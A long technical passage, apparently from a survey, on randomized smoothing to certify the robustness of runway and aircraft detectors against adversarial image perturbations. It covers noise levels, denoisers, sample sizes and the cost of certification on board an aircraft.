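*Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) treats the whole output as a single point. The user chooses how to measure the distance between outputs, such as in metres between positions or with a measure that also includes attitude. The smoothed output is the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the model's outputs on noisy copies of the input.

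To certify it, the method finds a radius *r*, in output units, such that the ball of radius *r* around the centre would still contain more than half of the outputs after any allowed perturbation. The smallest ball for the attacked image contains at least half of the outputs, so the two balls must share at least one output. That output is within *r* of both centres, so the centres are at most 2*r* apart.

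Finding the smallest ball exactly can be very hard. In practice, the method picks the sampled output with the smallest median distance to all the others, which weakens the guarantee to 3*r*. It therefore reports a pose that the pipeline produced for a noisy copy. The reference value is the smoothed output, so the objection about centring doesn't apply here either.

Kumar and Goldstein tested the method with a standard face detector on 50 images of celebrity faces from CelebA. They used 5,000 noisy copies to find the centre and 10,000 to certify it. With σ set to half the perturbation size, the median certificate guaranteed an IoU of at least 0.8 between the boxes before and after an attack, for ℓ2 perturbations from 0.1 to 0.5. This is much stronger than the result of median smoothing on COCO, but the tasks are very different, and the face guarantee is relative to the smoothed detector's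 own output, not the true box.

For a single number, center smoothing gives much weaker guarantees than percentiles. In the corner example, the 3*r* guarantee certifies the 5-pixel tolerance only up to R = 0.06. Finding the smallest interval exactly, which is easy for one number, raises this to 0.20, still far below 0.625. For the distance at 280 metres with independent corners, the sample sizes and settings of the face experiment would give a bound of about 34 metres at R = 0.36, compared with about 8 metres from percentiles. Center smoothing is therefore worth using only if the flight system needs one consistent pose. If the system uses distance, height and sideways offset separately, percentiles of the solver's output give tighter limits.

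## Choosing the noise level and preparing the detector for it

The corner examples assumed a jitter of 2 pixels at σ = 0.25. In a real detector, the jitter depends on σ and on how the developers prepared the network for noise. For the same agreement between noisy copies, a larger σ gives a larger radius, but it also hides the detail that makes the copies agree. At σ = 0.25, the noise has a standard deviation of 64 grey levels, so a detector must combine many pixels to find an aircraft that differs from the sky by 20 grey levels.

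### What a larger σ gains and costs

The 2019 ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues show both effects. The second column is calculated for α = 0.001.

| σ | Largest radius that 100,000 copies can certify | Accuracy without a certificate | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 67% | 49% at radius 0.5 |
| 0.50 | 1.9 | 57% | 37% at radius 1.0 |
| 1.00 | 3.8 | 44% | 12% at radius 3.0 |

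Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021) measured the trade-off between accuracy and certified radius on CIFAR-10 in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*. Among correctly classified images, the mean certified radius rose steadily from 0.34 at σ = 0.12 to 1.80 at σ = 3.00. When they counted misclassified images as zero, the mean peaked at 0.51 at σ = 0.50 and fell to 0.32 at σ = 3.00.

For box edges and corners, the bound on the median depends on the ratio of the jitter to σ, so doubling σ tightens the bound only if the jitter grows by less than a factor of two. In the earlier corner example, a jitter of 2 pixels at σ = 0.25 gave a bound of 2.9 pixels for R = 0.36. At σ = 0.50, a jitter of 3 pixels would reduce the bound to 2.2 pixels, and a jitter of 6 pixels would increase it to 4.3.

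A low σ is better for small aircraft, because the detector has to search for them. A frame of 2448 × 2048 pixels holds about 50,000 separate windows the size of the earlier 10 × 10 greyscale aircraft, which has a contrast of 20 grey levels. The last column of this table gives the average number of empty windows that, once noise is added, resemble the aircraft at least as closely as the real one typically does.

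| σ | Agreement needed for R = 0.36 | Agreement of an ideal detector that knows the position | Empty windows that resemble the aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 99.87% | 99.95% | practically none |
| 0.25 | 92.5% | 94.2% | 43 |
| 0.50 | 76.4% | 78.3% | 2,900 |

The detector can reach the 0.36 radius at all three noise levels if the target's approximate location is known, but only σ = 0.12 is workable if it has to search the whole frame. But even when every copy agrees, certifying that radius takes about 5,100 copies at σ = 0.12, compared with 89 at σ = 0.25.

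### Shrinking decision regions

A large σ harms some classes more than others. Noise moves an image by about σ√*d*. If a classifier predicts "aircraft" only for images inside a ball of radius *r*, and σ√*d* exceeds *r*, most noisy copies land outside the ball. The smoothed classifier then never predicts "aircraft", even for the image at the centre. Mohapatra and colleagues prove results of this kind for bounded regions and for narrow cones. With two classes, they find that a region on one side of a flat boundary shrinks unless it fills that whole side.

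In their CIFAR-10 tests, accuracy ranged from 68% for the worst class to 93% for the best at σ = 0.12, and from 21% to 73% at σ = 1.00. Their theory implies that a class confined to the volume spanned by the training images loses all its certificates above σ = 0.71. Cohen and colleagues still certified ImageNet photographs at σ = 1.00, so training on noise must have extended the class regions far beyond natural images.

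In a runway or aircraft detector, the object class is the most likely to shrink, since "nothing here" covers almost every other image. Averages over the whole frame would hide this loss, because a detector that stopped reporting aircraft would still have excellent certificates for empty sky. Developers therefore need to measure recall for the objects themselves at each σ.

### Training on noisy images

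In a high-dimensional image space, noisy photographs hardly overlap with clean ones, so smoothing gives a network trained on clean images inputs unlike its training data. Mohapatra and colleagues measured the effect on an ImageNet classifier trained without noise. Its median per-class accuracy was 78% on clean images, 10% under smoothing at σ = 0.25 and zero at σ = 0.50. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.50, accuracy was zero for more than three quarters of the classes and 98% for one, which suggests that the network gave nearly every noisy image the same label.

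The simplest way to prepare the detector is to add fresh Gaussian noise at the chosen σ to each training image and keep the label unchanged, as Cohen and colleagues did. This also works for boxes and corners, because noise does not change their positions in the image. It requires a separate training run for each σ but adds no computation to a forward pass in flight.

Training with noise widens the regions of compact classes, which offsets some but not all of the shrinkage. Drawing ten noise samples per training image instead of one raised the worst class in the CIFAR-10 tests from 55% to 68% at σ = 0.25. With 50 samples, it fell to 48%, and at σ = 0.50 it fell to zero.

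Later training methods do better than plain noise training. SmoothAdv trains on attacks against the smoothed classifier, and MACER trains directly for a larger certified radius. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) lists CIFAR-10 results for both. At radius 0.5, plain noise training certifies 43% of images, MACER 59% and SmoothAdv 63%. Adapting these methods to detectors would take some work, since both are designed around class labels.

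### Placing a denoiser before the detector

A denoiser is a network that takes a noisy image and estimates the clean one. Like a crop, it can be the first step of the base function, so the detector stays unchanged and the certificate still applies to the original frame. The developer has to train the denoiser, usually for one σ, and then run it on every noisy copy, which adds computing time.

Chiang and colleagues used DnCNN, a small convolutional denoiser, in their COCO tests. With their best way of sorting and binning boxes, removing the denoiser cut average precision from 32.04% to 9.49% and certified average precision from 4.18% to 0.44%. Averaged across all four ways of binning, the losses were about 20 and 2.5 points, respectively. Compared with YOLOv3's score without smoothing, the denoiser recovered a little more than half of the average precision lost to noise.

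The low certified scores on COCO come from a detector that used a denoiser but wasn't retrained on noise. The experiment didn't test a retrained detector, which might do considerably better.

The denoiser's training target also matters. Denoisers usually learn to minimise the squared difference between their output and the clean image. Salman and colleagues, who introduced denoised smoothing in 2020, also tried training the denoiser so that the classifier gives the same answer on the denoised image as on the clean one. Hedayatnia and colleagues report that this second target works better. For a runway detector, the equivalent target would penalise changes in the detected box or corners.

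### Diffusion models and what they leave behind

A diffusion model learns to remove noise at many levels, so one model can serve every σ in a tuning sweep. Carlini and colleagues introduced its use for smoothing in 2022. They find the diffusion step whose noise level matches σ, rescale the noisy image to suit that step, and run the model once to estimate the noise. They then subtract the estimate to get the denoised image. Running the full chain of steps would take longer and let errors accumulate.

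Hedayatnia and colleagues show why the result still differs from a natural image. If *e* is the actual noise, scaled to a standard deviation of 1, and *ê* is the model's estimate, the denoised image is

*x* + σ(*e* − *ê*).

The classifier therefore receives the clean image plus σ times the estimation error. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the denoised versions differed more from the clean ones as σ increased, both in pixel values and on a measure of perceived similarity. A classifier trained only on natural images isn't prepared for this remaining error.

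One remedy is to fine-tune the classifier on denoised images. Hedayatnia and colleagues go further by first adjusting the noise, usually in a single step, so that the denoised image misleads the classifier, and then training on that image. This adds computation during training but not at run time. They report these certified accuracies on ImageNet.

| Classifier behind the diffusion denoiser | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
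|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on natural images only | 62% | 54% | 30% | 13% |
| Fine-tuned on denoised images | 68% | 59% | 39% | 22% |
| Fine-tuned on misleading denoised images | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

The test used 100 images, so the 6-point gain in the last row at radius 0.5 is six images and could easily be chance. The gain from fine-tuning at all is more convincing because it is larger and appears at every radius. The system is also far bigger than the 2019 one, with a 552-million-parameter diffusion model followed by an 87-million-parameter classifier.

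At small radii, a denoiser may not justify the extra computation. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.25, SmoothAdv certified 74.9% of the images without one, compared with 69.6% for the best diffusion result. At radius 1.0, SmoothAdv certified 39.6%, compared with 46.6% for the best diffusion result. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) instead trains the model on the connection between noisy and clean images, and claims better results than classical smoothing with a fraction of the computation that diffusion-based methods need.

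### Retraining a small part of the network

In *Certified PEFTSmoothing*, Fu and Wang (2024) adapt a large pretrained classifier to noise without retraining all of it. They freeze a vision transformer with 86.6 million parameters and train small additions on noisy images. One of these, LoRA, trains only 81,000 parameters, adding the product of two thin matrices to some of the network's weight matrices. Another puts trainable inputs, called prompts, before each layer, and a third inserts small extra layers called adapters.

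On ImageNet at σ = 0.50, LoRA reached 61.1%, close to the 62.4% from retraining every parameter. Prompts reached 38.7% and adapters 24.1%, so training only a small number of parameters isn't enough by itself to come close to full retraining. Fu and Wang acknowledge that a diffusion denoiser scored higher on ImageNet, though its inference was much slower.

Their claim of over 98% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, 20 points more than denoised smoothing, needs more caution. They label their table's columns by noise level, but their figures for older methods match those that Hedayatnia and colleagues list by certified radius, so the new and old figures may measure different things.

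In the same table, the ImageNet LoRA model has a clean accuracy of only 3.9%. A smoothed classifier cannot certify more images than it labels correctly, so this figure probably describes the tuned network run once without noise. If so, a base network can be far less accurate than the smoothed classifier built from it.

LoRA would suit a system that changes σ during the approach, because the system could store a small set of added weights for each noise level. But Fu and Wang tested large transformers. A prompt-tuned ResNet, an older convolutional design, adapted less well to the noisy images, and the compact convolutional detectors common in runway research may behave more like the ResNet.

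### Erased aircraft and invented edges

A denoiser trained to minimise squared error can at best output the average of all clean images that could have produced the noisy one. If most of those images show empty sky, the average shows almost empty sky.

This effect can be strong for the 10 × 10 aircraft. Consider an ideal denoiser designed for images in which exactly one of 50,000 equally likely windows contains the aircraft. At σ = 0.25, a typical noisy copy raises the true window's probability about 137-fold, to only 0.3%. The denoiser therefore restores 0.3% of the contrast, or about 0.05 of 20 grey levels. At σ = 0.12, it restores nearly all of the contrast.

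The denoiser's training images matter most between these noise levels. At σ = 0.15, the same ideal denoiser keeps 94% of the aircraft's contrast, but it would keep only 2% if just one in a thousand of its training images contained such an aircraft. A denoiser trained on everyday photographs could therefore remove an aircraft that a detector trained on noisy flight images would find.

A denoiser can also make the opposite error and draw a plausible runway edge where the noise has hidden the real one. Carlini and colleagues call this hallucination. If the invented edge moves from copy to copy, the percentile bounds widen and the problem is visible in the certificate. But when the denoiser draws the edge in the same wrong place every time, the bounds are narrow and the certificate looks strong even though the answer is wrong.

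The experiments described here used everyday photographs and handwritten digits, and their main scores do not separate small objects from large ones, so they do not measure how a denoiser affects a distant aircraft or runway. A developer could test this by inserting aircraft of known size and contrast into real frames, adding noise, and measuring how much contrast remains after denoising. Running the same test on empty frames would show how often the denoiser produces an object that isn't there.

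### Why the image should not set its own σ

Distant objects need a low σ and near ones tolerate a high one, so σ should change during the approach. But a system that sets σ from the image loses the standard guarantee, because an attacker who alters the image may also change σ.

Súkeník and colleagues calculated how little σ may vary. If the noise level differs before and after the attack, the worst-case classifier has a spherical boundary instead of a flat one and can distinguish the two cases by the amount of noise alone. The table gives the smallest permitted ratio of the lower σ to the higher when 99.9% of the noisy copies agree. The last two rows are calculated from their theorem.

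| Colour image | Smallest permitted ratio |
|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 0.953 |
| 256 × 256 | 0.994 |
| 1024 × 1024 | 0.9985 |
| 2448 × 2048 | 0.9993 |

Meeting these limits is necessary, but a useful radius requires the two values to be even closer. In the largest frame, σ must vary by less than 0.07% within the certified radius. A system might set σ in proportion to the runway's apparent width. At 3,000 metres, the LARD 2.0 runway is 13.3 pixels wide, so a one-pixel error would change σ by 7.5%, more than a hundred times the limit.

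One way around the problem is to choose σ from a short list and prove that the choice stays the same throughout the certified region. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), which is unrelated to the two-sub-image method of the same name, proves that the usual certificate holds under this condition. The choice of σ then needs its own certificate, whose radius would be close to zero near the distance at which the system switches from one σ to the next.

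Another approach limits how much all the noisy copies of an image can reveal in total. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) builds on Adaptive Randomized Smoothing, a 2024 method by Lyu and colleagues that lets a later step depend on an earlier noisy one while keeping a rigorous guarantee. By the standard rule for combining independent Gaussian noise, two copies at σ = 0.50 and σ = 0.29 together reveal about as much as one at σ = 0.25. A system could find the runway in the first copy, examine a crop around it in the second, and certify the result as if σ were 0.25.

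Taking the distance from navigation data is still simpler, because an attacker who can alter only the image cannot change σ. This protection fails if the attacker can also falsify the navigation signal. For other aircraft, the distance is usually unknown in advance, so σ would have to suit the smallest aircraft the system must detect.

### A tuning procedure

With σ tied to the distance from navigation data, a developer can choose its values by experiment.

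1. Fix the required radius R in the original frame, the IoU or pixel tolerance, the failure probability and the number of copies. Check R against the contrast limit for the faintest object that matters.

2. Divide the recordings by approach, not by frame, into training, tuning and test sets. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a random split would put near-copies of the training images into the test set. Sort the tuning frames into distance bins, such as 6,000 to 3,000 metres, 3,000 to 1,500, 1,500 to 700 and 700 to 280.

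3. Choose the values of σ to try. The sample size sets the lowest useful one. With the 2,000 copies and 99.999% confidence that Chiang and colleagues used, no σ below about 0.14 can certify a radius of 0.36. A reasonable sweep would be 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.50. Where a bin allows pixel averaging, convert R to the smaller image first.

4. Prepare the detector separately for each σ, with the same training effort each time. Otherwise the sweep compares training quality as well as noise.

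5. For each bin and each σ, measure the smoothed detector's recall on clean frames and its certified recall at R. Count false detections too, including on frames without a runway. One batch of noisy copies gives the certified recall at every radius of interest, so only a new σ requires new forward passes.

6. In each bin, discard any σ with too little clean recall or too many false detections, then take the one with the highest certified recall. If clean recall is high but certified recall is low, look at the spread of the outputs. Narrow spreads with too few copies call for a larger sample, while wide ones call for better preparation or a smaller R. If no σ passes in the most distant bin, certification has to start closer to the runway.

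7. Freeze the table of distances and σ values and run it once on the test approaches. The tuning scores are too optimistic, because the developer picked the best of several results on the same data.

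## How many forward passes a frame needs

The tuning procedure starts from a fixed sample count *n*. Each noisy copy of the frame requires one forward pass, so *n* largely determines whether a smoothed detector can run in flight. The smallest usable *n* depends only on the required radius, the noise level and the failure probability, so improving the detector cannot lower it.

### The smallest sample that gives a bound

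For a perturbation of up to ε, median smoothing limits the upward movement of a box edge by the percentile Φ(ε/σ) of its position under noise. At ε = 0.36 and σ = 0.25, this is the 92.5th percentile. The system can't compute the percentile exactly, so it needs a sampled value that almost certainly lies at or above it. The most cautious choice is the largest position among the *n* copies. It fails only if all *n* positions fall below the percentile, which has probability Φ(ε/σ)^*n*. Keeping this probability at or below α requires

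*n* ≥ ln(1/α) / (−ln Φ(ε/σ)).

With fewer copies, no sampled value can safely serve as the upper bound, so the bound is infinite. The table uses α = 0.00001, which Chiang and colleagues chose for each bound on COCO.

| ε/σ | Radius at σ = 0.25 | Smallest *n* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 17 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 67 |
| 1.44 | 0.36 | 148 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 501 |
| 3 | 0.75 | about 8,500 |
| 4 | 1.00 | about 360,000 |

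Even a radius of zero takes 17 passes. The system still has to find a value above the median, and the probability that 16 copies all fall below it is 1 in 65,536, slightly more than α.

The minimum sample of 148 gives a finite but loose bound, since the largest position usually lies well beyond the 92.5th percentile. A larger sample lets the system discard the most extreme positions and use one closer to the percentile. This table assumes Gaussian jitter with a standard deviation of 2 pixels, as in the corner example, and the same ε, σ and α.

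| Copies | Position used as the upper bound | Typical bound on the median's movement | Copies in which the detector may miss the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | largest | 5.3 pixels | 0 |
| 500 | 15th largest | 3.8 pixels | 14 |
| 2,000 | 102nd largest | 3.3 pixels | 101 |
| 10,000 | about 640th largest | 3.0 pixels | about 640 |
| no sampling error | 92.5th percentile | 2.9 pixels | 7.5% of copies |

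The last column may matter more than the pixels. A missed detection counts as an infinite coordinate, so with 148 copies a single miss makes the certified bound infinite. A detector that finds the runway in 99% of noisy copies would get a finite bound on only 23% of frames with 148 copies, but on nearly all of them with 500. If it finds the runway in 96% of copies, it would get a finite bound on about one frame in ten with 500 copies and on more than 99% with 2,000. A realistic number of passes per frame is therefore 500 to 2,000, rather than 148.

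The number of passes also affects the reported box. The percentile lemma bounds the exact median, but the system reports the median of a sample, which adds sampling error. To cover that error at the same confidence, a certificate computed on a clean frame has to use roughly the 94th percentile instead of the 92.5th if the system runs 2,000 copies in flight, and roughly the 97th if it runs 148.

### Why more passes add little radius

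Solving the same formula for the radius gives the earlier limit for a classifier, σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/*n*)). At α = 0.001, this limit is 1.5σ with 100 copies, 2.5σ with 1,000, 3.2σ with 10,000 and 3.8σ with 100,000, so each tenfold increase in computation adds less than the one before.

At a fixed σ, increasing the radius from 2σ to 3σ takes 17 times as many passes, and increasing it from 3σ to 4σ takes another 43 times as many. A developer who needs a larger radius will therefore usually do better to raise σ than *n*, provided the detector can tolerate the noise.

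### Failure probabilities over an approach

An α of 0.00001 applies to each bound separately. During a 60-second approach, a detector running at ten frames a second processes 600 frames. If each frame has one box with five outputs (four edges and a label), and each output has a lower and an upper bound, the detector produces 6,000 bounds. The chance that at least one is false can be as high as 6%.

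As with tiles, this total is the sum of the individual probabilities, which is valid even though the bounds for one frame share the same noisy copies. If the failures were independent, the total would be 5.8%, only slightly below the sum.

A stricter α adds few passes because it enters the formula through a logarithm. To reduce the total to 0.1%, each statement needs an α of about 0.00000017, which raises the minimum at ε/σ = 1.44 from 148 passes to 201. Ten boxes per frame instead of one would raise the minimum to 230. A total of one in a billion for a single box would take only 378 passes. At 2,000 copies, reducing the total from 6% to 0.1% widens the typical bound in the corner example by less than a tenth of a pixel.

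These probabilities account only for the random noise, and a false certificate causes harm only if someone or something also produces a perturbation that exploits it. The calculation assumes fresh noise that the attacker cannot predict. If the system used the same 201 noise patterns on every frame, an attacker who knew them could search for an image that produces a misleading answer with those patterns. If the chance of a sampling error is one in a billion, a faulty random number generator or a software error is probably a greater risk.

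### Accepting a smaller radius

The simplest way to save passes is to use fewer copies and certify less. In *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024) measured how much this lowers the average certified radius for the classifiers of Cohen and colleagues at α = 0.001. The table gives their results.

| Dataset and σ | 100 copies | 1,000 copies | 10,000 copies |
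|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 0.203 | 0.319 | 0.385 |
| ImageNet, 0.25 | 0.208 | 0.333 | 0.477 |
| ImageNet, 0.50 | 0.326 | 0.602 | 0.734 |
| ImageNet, 1.00 | 0.425 | 0.663 | 0.875 |

They describe the usual loss as about 20%. This fits the CIFAR-10 results when the sample shrinks from 10,000 to 1,000, but on ImageNet the loss ranges from 18% to 30%.

They also derive a rule for predicting the loss. With a finite sample, the lower bound on *p*_A lies roughly *z*√(*p*_A(1 − *p*_A)/*n*) below the true value, where *z* is 3.09 for α = 0.001. The resulting radius is about 1 − Θ*z*/√*n* times the radius that unlimited sampling would give. Θ lies between 1.64 and 2, depending on how the vote shares vary across images. The rule predicts a loss of 16% to 20% at 1,000 copies and 51% to 62% at 100. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* refines this analysis and applies it to models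 that combine images and text.

The rule relies on a normal approximation that needs at least 30 copies and vote shares not too close to 1. The approximation only helps to plan the sample size, or to give up on an image when more copies are unlikely to reach the required radius. It doesn't weaken the certificates, which still use the exact binomial bound, and giving up early never creates a certificate. Certifying as soon as the ordinary bound looks good enough is unsafe, however, because that bound is valid only for a sample size chosen beforehand.

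The same saving carries over to box edges and corners. In the corner example with a tolerance of 5 pixels, exact percentiles gave a radius of 0.625. With α = 0.00001, a typical sample of 10,000 copies certifies a radius of about 0.58, 2,000 copies about 0.53 and 1,000 about 0.50. If a system requires a fixed radius, however, outputs whose certified radius drops below it lose their certificates. Seferis and colleagues estimate that certified accuracy at a given radius falls by at most *z*/√*n*, or about 10 percentage points at 1,000 copies, if the vote shares above one half are evenly spread.

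### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

A fixed sample size wastes passes on easy frames. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, avoids this with confidence sequences, which give a new interval for *p*_A after every noisy copy. With probability at least 1 − α, all the intervals contain the true value, so the procedure can check the results after each copy and stop at any point without losing the guarantee.

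In one construction, a gambler bets on whether the next copy will give the expected answer, at odds that would be fair if the true share were some value *p*. In a fair game, the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/α times the initial stake is at most α, so the procedure rules out *p* if that happens. It can test every possible *p* at once from a single betting record. Another construction computes ordinary intervals only after 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on copies, and divides α among these checks.

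To decide whether a CIFAR-10 image had a certified radius of at least 0.5, the betting method needed 531 copies on average. An earlier method by Horváth and colleagues, which tries sample sizes of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 in turn, needed 1,976. At radius 2.0, the averages were 2,130 and 4,623. Lin and colleagues also timed the betting method on ImageNet, using a noise-trained network at σ = 0.5. The method took 24.9 seconds per image, compared with 123.5 for standard smoothing with 100,000 copies, and certified almost the same share of images at radius 0.5 (45.6% and 45.4%).

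Near the minimum sample, the betting method can need more copies than a sample size fixed in advance. At ε/σ = 1.44 and α = 0.00001, it needs 189 copies to confirm a unanimous vote, compared with 148 for the fixed sample. It saves most when a fixed sample would be far too large, or when the frame is far from qualifying for a certificate. If only half the copies give the expected answer, it can show that the rate is below the required 92.5% after about 20 copies. For an aircraft, the slowest frame matters more than the average, so the system would need an upper limit on *n* and would have to go without a certificate when it reached that limit.

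Early stopping also works for percentiles because each bound can be checked with a yes-or-no test, such as whether the left edge lies at or below pixel 303 in at least 92.5% of noisy copies. The limit of 303 must be fixed before the test begins. It can be chosen from a small first batch, but the test must then use fresh copies. The four edges need eight such tests. The tests can share copies, but sampling must continue until the slowest one finishes.

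Eight separate tests are better than a single test of whether the whole box lies within its limits. If the box lies within them in 92.5% of the copies, the single test does guarantee that every median stays within its limits under attack. But if the edges vary independently, the limits have to be 2.34 standard deviations from the median, instead of 1.44 with separate tests. The stricter α that eight tests require adds only a few dozen passes.

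Voráček also improves the standard confidence interval for a fixed sample, which is wider than necessary when nearly all copies agree because *n* copies give only *n* + 1 possible counts and therefore *n* + 1 possible bounds. His version draws a random number to interpolate between neighbouring bounds. If all 100 copies agree at α = 0.001, the typical radius rises from 1.50σ to 1.55σ. The same method could choose between neighbouring ranks for a box edge. However, two identical sets of detections could then receive different certificates, which may be awkward to explain in a safety case.

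### Choosing the sample size for each frame

Input-specific methods run a small trial batch, estimate how hard the image is and then choose *n*. Chen and colleagues (2022) choose it to limit how much radius is lost by using a smaller sample. Voráček points out that this limit is only a heuristic and that a confidence sequence can achieve the same aim with a guarantee. The savings were modest in tests by Lin and colleagues, where the time per image fell from 123.5 to 109.9 seconds on ImageNet and from 9.8 to 6.6 seconds on CIFAR-10.

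With video, the system can choose *n* from the previous frame instead of a trial batch, which takes fewer forward passes. Choosing *n* from the image does not weaken the certificate, although choosing the crop or σ that way does. The smoothed detector is the same for every *n*, and the confidence bound holds as long as the system fixes *n* before drawing the new noise. An attacker might still make the previous frame look easy, so that the next sample is too small, or make it look hard to waste computing time. This would reduce the number of certificates but would not make them false. The method works equally well for labels, boxes and corners.

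### Reusing earlier passes

*Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing* (Nirala, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) describes incremental certification, which transfers a certificate from one network to a slightly different one, such as a compressed version for a smaller processor. During the full certification of the original network, the software stores the random seeds that generate the noise. It then runs the new network on a smaller set of the same noisy copies, for example 10,000 instead of 100,000, and counts how often the two networks disagree. If the true disagreement rate is at most ζ, the new network's vote share is at least *p*_A − ζ, which gives a radius of σΦ⁻¹(*p*_A − ζ).

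The method saves forward passes because a small disagreement rate is easier to estimate precisely than a vote share. Nirala and colleagues adapted it to image classifiers that use text prompts to define their classes. A new prompt changes such a classifier more than compression does, and the speed-up on ImageNet ranged from 0.94 to 1.68 times, so in the worst case the method was slower than certifying the new classifier from scratch.

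For aircraft, this could help engineers repeat their certification tests on the ground after updating or compressing a detector. It can handle box edges if the comparison tests whether each edge stays within its limits.

It is much less useful from one video frame to the next. In principle, software could treat the new frame as a change to the network and count how often the outputs for the two frames disagree under the same noise. But confirming that the disagreement rate is below 1% at α = 0.00001 takes at least 1,146 noisy copies, even if they never disagree, while certifying the new frame from scratch at ε/σ = 1.44 can take as few as 148.

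Nirala and colleagues gained far more by storing the image network's output for every noisy copy. A new prompt changes only a final step that takes little compute, so this made certification 46 times faster on ImageNet without weakening the guarantee. The stored outputs can't be reused for a new frame, but a runway detector and an aircraft detector that share most of their layers could run those layers once per noisy copy and certify both sets of outputs, provided both use the same σ.

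### Learned surrogates

A surrogate is a second network that predicts the result of the vote from the clean image. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) starts with a copy of the base classifier, counts its votes on noisy versions of each training image, then retrains the copy's final part to predict those vote shares from the clean image alone. One forward pass replaces up to 10,000, and certified accuracy stays within 0.84 percentage points of direct sampling. Preparing the training data takes so much computation that the method saves computation overall only after about 100,000 images.

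An earlier surrogate by Bhardwaj and colleagues had no formal guarantee. Park and colleagues add a guarantee through conformal calibration. On a separate set of images, they compare the surrogate's predictions with lower bounds from direct sampling and find an offset that covers nearly all of the surrogate's overestimates. For each new image, they subtract the offset from the predicted share before computing the radius.

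Like the guarantee from conformal prediction for runway detectors, this guarantee holds only on average and does not cover attacked frames. The surrogate is an ordinary network, so an attacker may be able to change the image until the surrogate predicts a large vote share that direct sampling would not find.

The certificate also covers only the smoothed classifier, but the deployed system returns the surrogate's answer. An attacker may be able to change that answer with a perturbation within the certified radius, so a detector that used only the surrogate in flight would lose the protection, as it would if it used only the base network.

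Conformal calibration also needs about 1/γ independent images to achieve a failure rate of γ, so a rate of 0.00001 takes roughly 100,000 images. LARD 2.0 has about 110,000 frames, and those from the same approach are far from independent. The method covers only classification. One could train a surrogate to predict percentiles of box edges, but it would have the same weaknesses. The safest use for it would be to choose *n* before the system samples the real detector.

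### Laplace-bridged smoothing

Laplace-bridged smoothing, the method of Lin and colleagues, needs no trained surrogate. It replaces most of the forward passes with the linear approximation described earlier. This approximation and an estimate of the uncertainty in the final layer's weights give a Gaussian distribution over the class scores, which a further approximation converts into a Dirichlet distribution over the class probabilities. The method draws 100,000 samples from the Dirichlet, counts how often each class has the highest probability, and applies the usual confidence bound.

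Certifying an ImageNet image took 10.8 seconds with the approximation, compared with 123.5 seconds for standard smoothing. But the confidence bound applies only to samples from the approximation, so drawing more samples would bring the bound closer to the approximate vote share even if that share were completely wrong.

The paper's own results suggest that it often is. They include CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, tested at σ = 0.5.

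| Certified radius | Vote share needed | Images certified by direct sampling | Images certified by Laplace-bridged smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 8.4% | 85.4% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 0.8% | 81.1% |
| 1.0 | 98% | 0.0% | 75.2% |

Both methods are meant to estimate how often the base network gives the correct label under noise. Direct sampling measures this by running the network on 100,000 noisy copies of an image. Sampling error can hide a vote share barely above one half, but it cannot explain the second row, where a certificate means that the network labels at least 84% of the noisy copies correctly. Laplace-bridged smoothing certifies 81.1% of the images at that level, while direct sampling certifies only 0.8%. If both columns describe the same kind of network, as the paper indicates, most of the Laplace-bridged certificates are false for the smoothed classifier, even though the stated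 failure probability was 0.1%.

Defending the method as certifying a new classifier, defined by the Dirichlet distribution, would require a proof for that classifier. The radius formula applies to vote shares obtained by adding Gaussian noise to the input of one fixed function. The Dirichlet distribution comes from a separate linear approximation at each image, so its shares may change faster between neighbouring images than the theorem allows.

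Lin and colleagues prove that the Dirichlet distribution is close to the one implied by Gaussian class scores when those scores vary little, with an error that shrinks roughly in proportion to their covariance. They argue that certification mostly takes place under such conditions. This reasonably justifies the last approximation, but not the earlier step from the real network to Gaussian scores. That step assumes small noise, whereas the noise has an ℓ2 norm of about 28 for a CIFAR-10 image at σ = 0.5, and about 970 for a 2448 × 2048 colour frame at σ = 0.25.

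The theorem also gives no value for its constant and does not subtract the approximation error from the vote share. A valid certificate would need to bound the error of the whole chain numerically and subtract that bound from the vote share before computing the radius.

Tests on networks trained with noise give another reason for caution about Laplace-bridged smoothing. In the same tests, noise training raised the result of direct sampling at radius zero from 8.4% to 63.4%, because the networks labeled noisy images better. The certified accuracy of Laplace-bridged smoothing fell slightly, when it should have risen substantially if the method tracked the real votes. Lin and colleagues explain that noise training spreads out the class scores and makes the approximation more cautious.

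Nirala and colleagues used a similar shortcut but presented it more cautiously. They fitted a Gaussian distribution to the image network's outputs on real noisy copies and sampled from it instead of storing the outputs. This raised their speed-up from 46 times to 137 times. Some of the resulting radii were slightly too large, and subtracting one percentage point from the leading vote share almost always corrected this. They still call the method heuristic and do not claim it gives provable certificates.

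## Whether the computation fits on board during approach and landing

In the running example, with a radius of 0.36 at σ = 0.25, a certificate takes at least 148 forward passes, and realistically 500 to 2,000. A LARD 2.0 approach, from 6,000 to 280 metres before the threshold, lasts 82 seconds at 70 metres per second. The number of certificates that fit into that time depends mainly on image size and processor speed.

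### Frame rates and processors in existing systems

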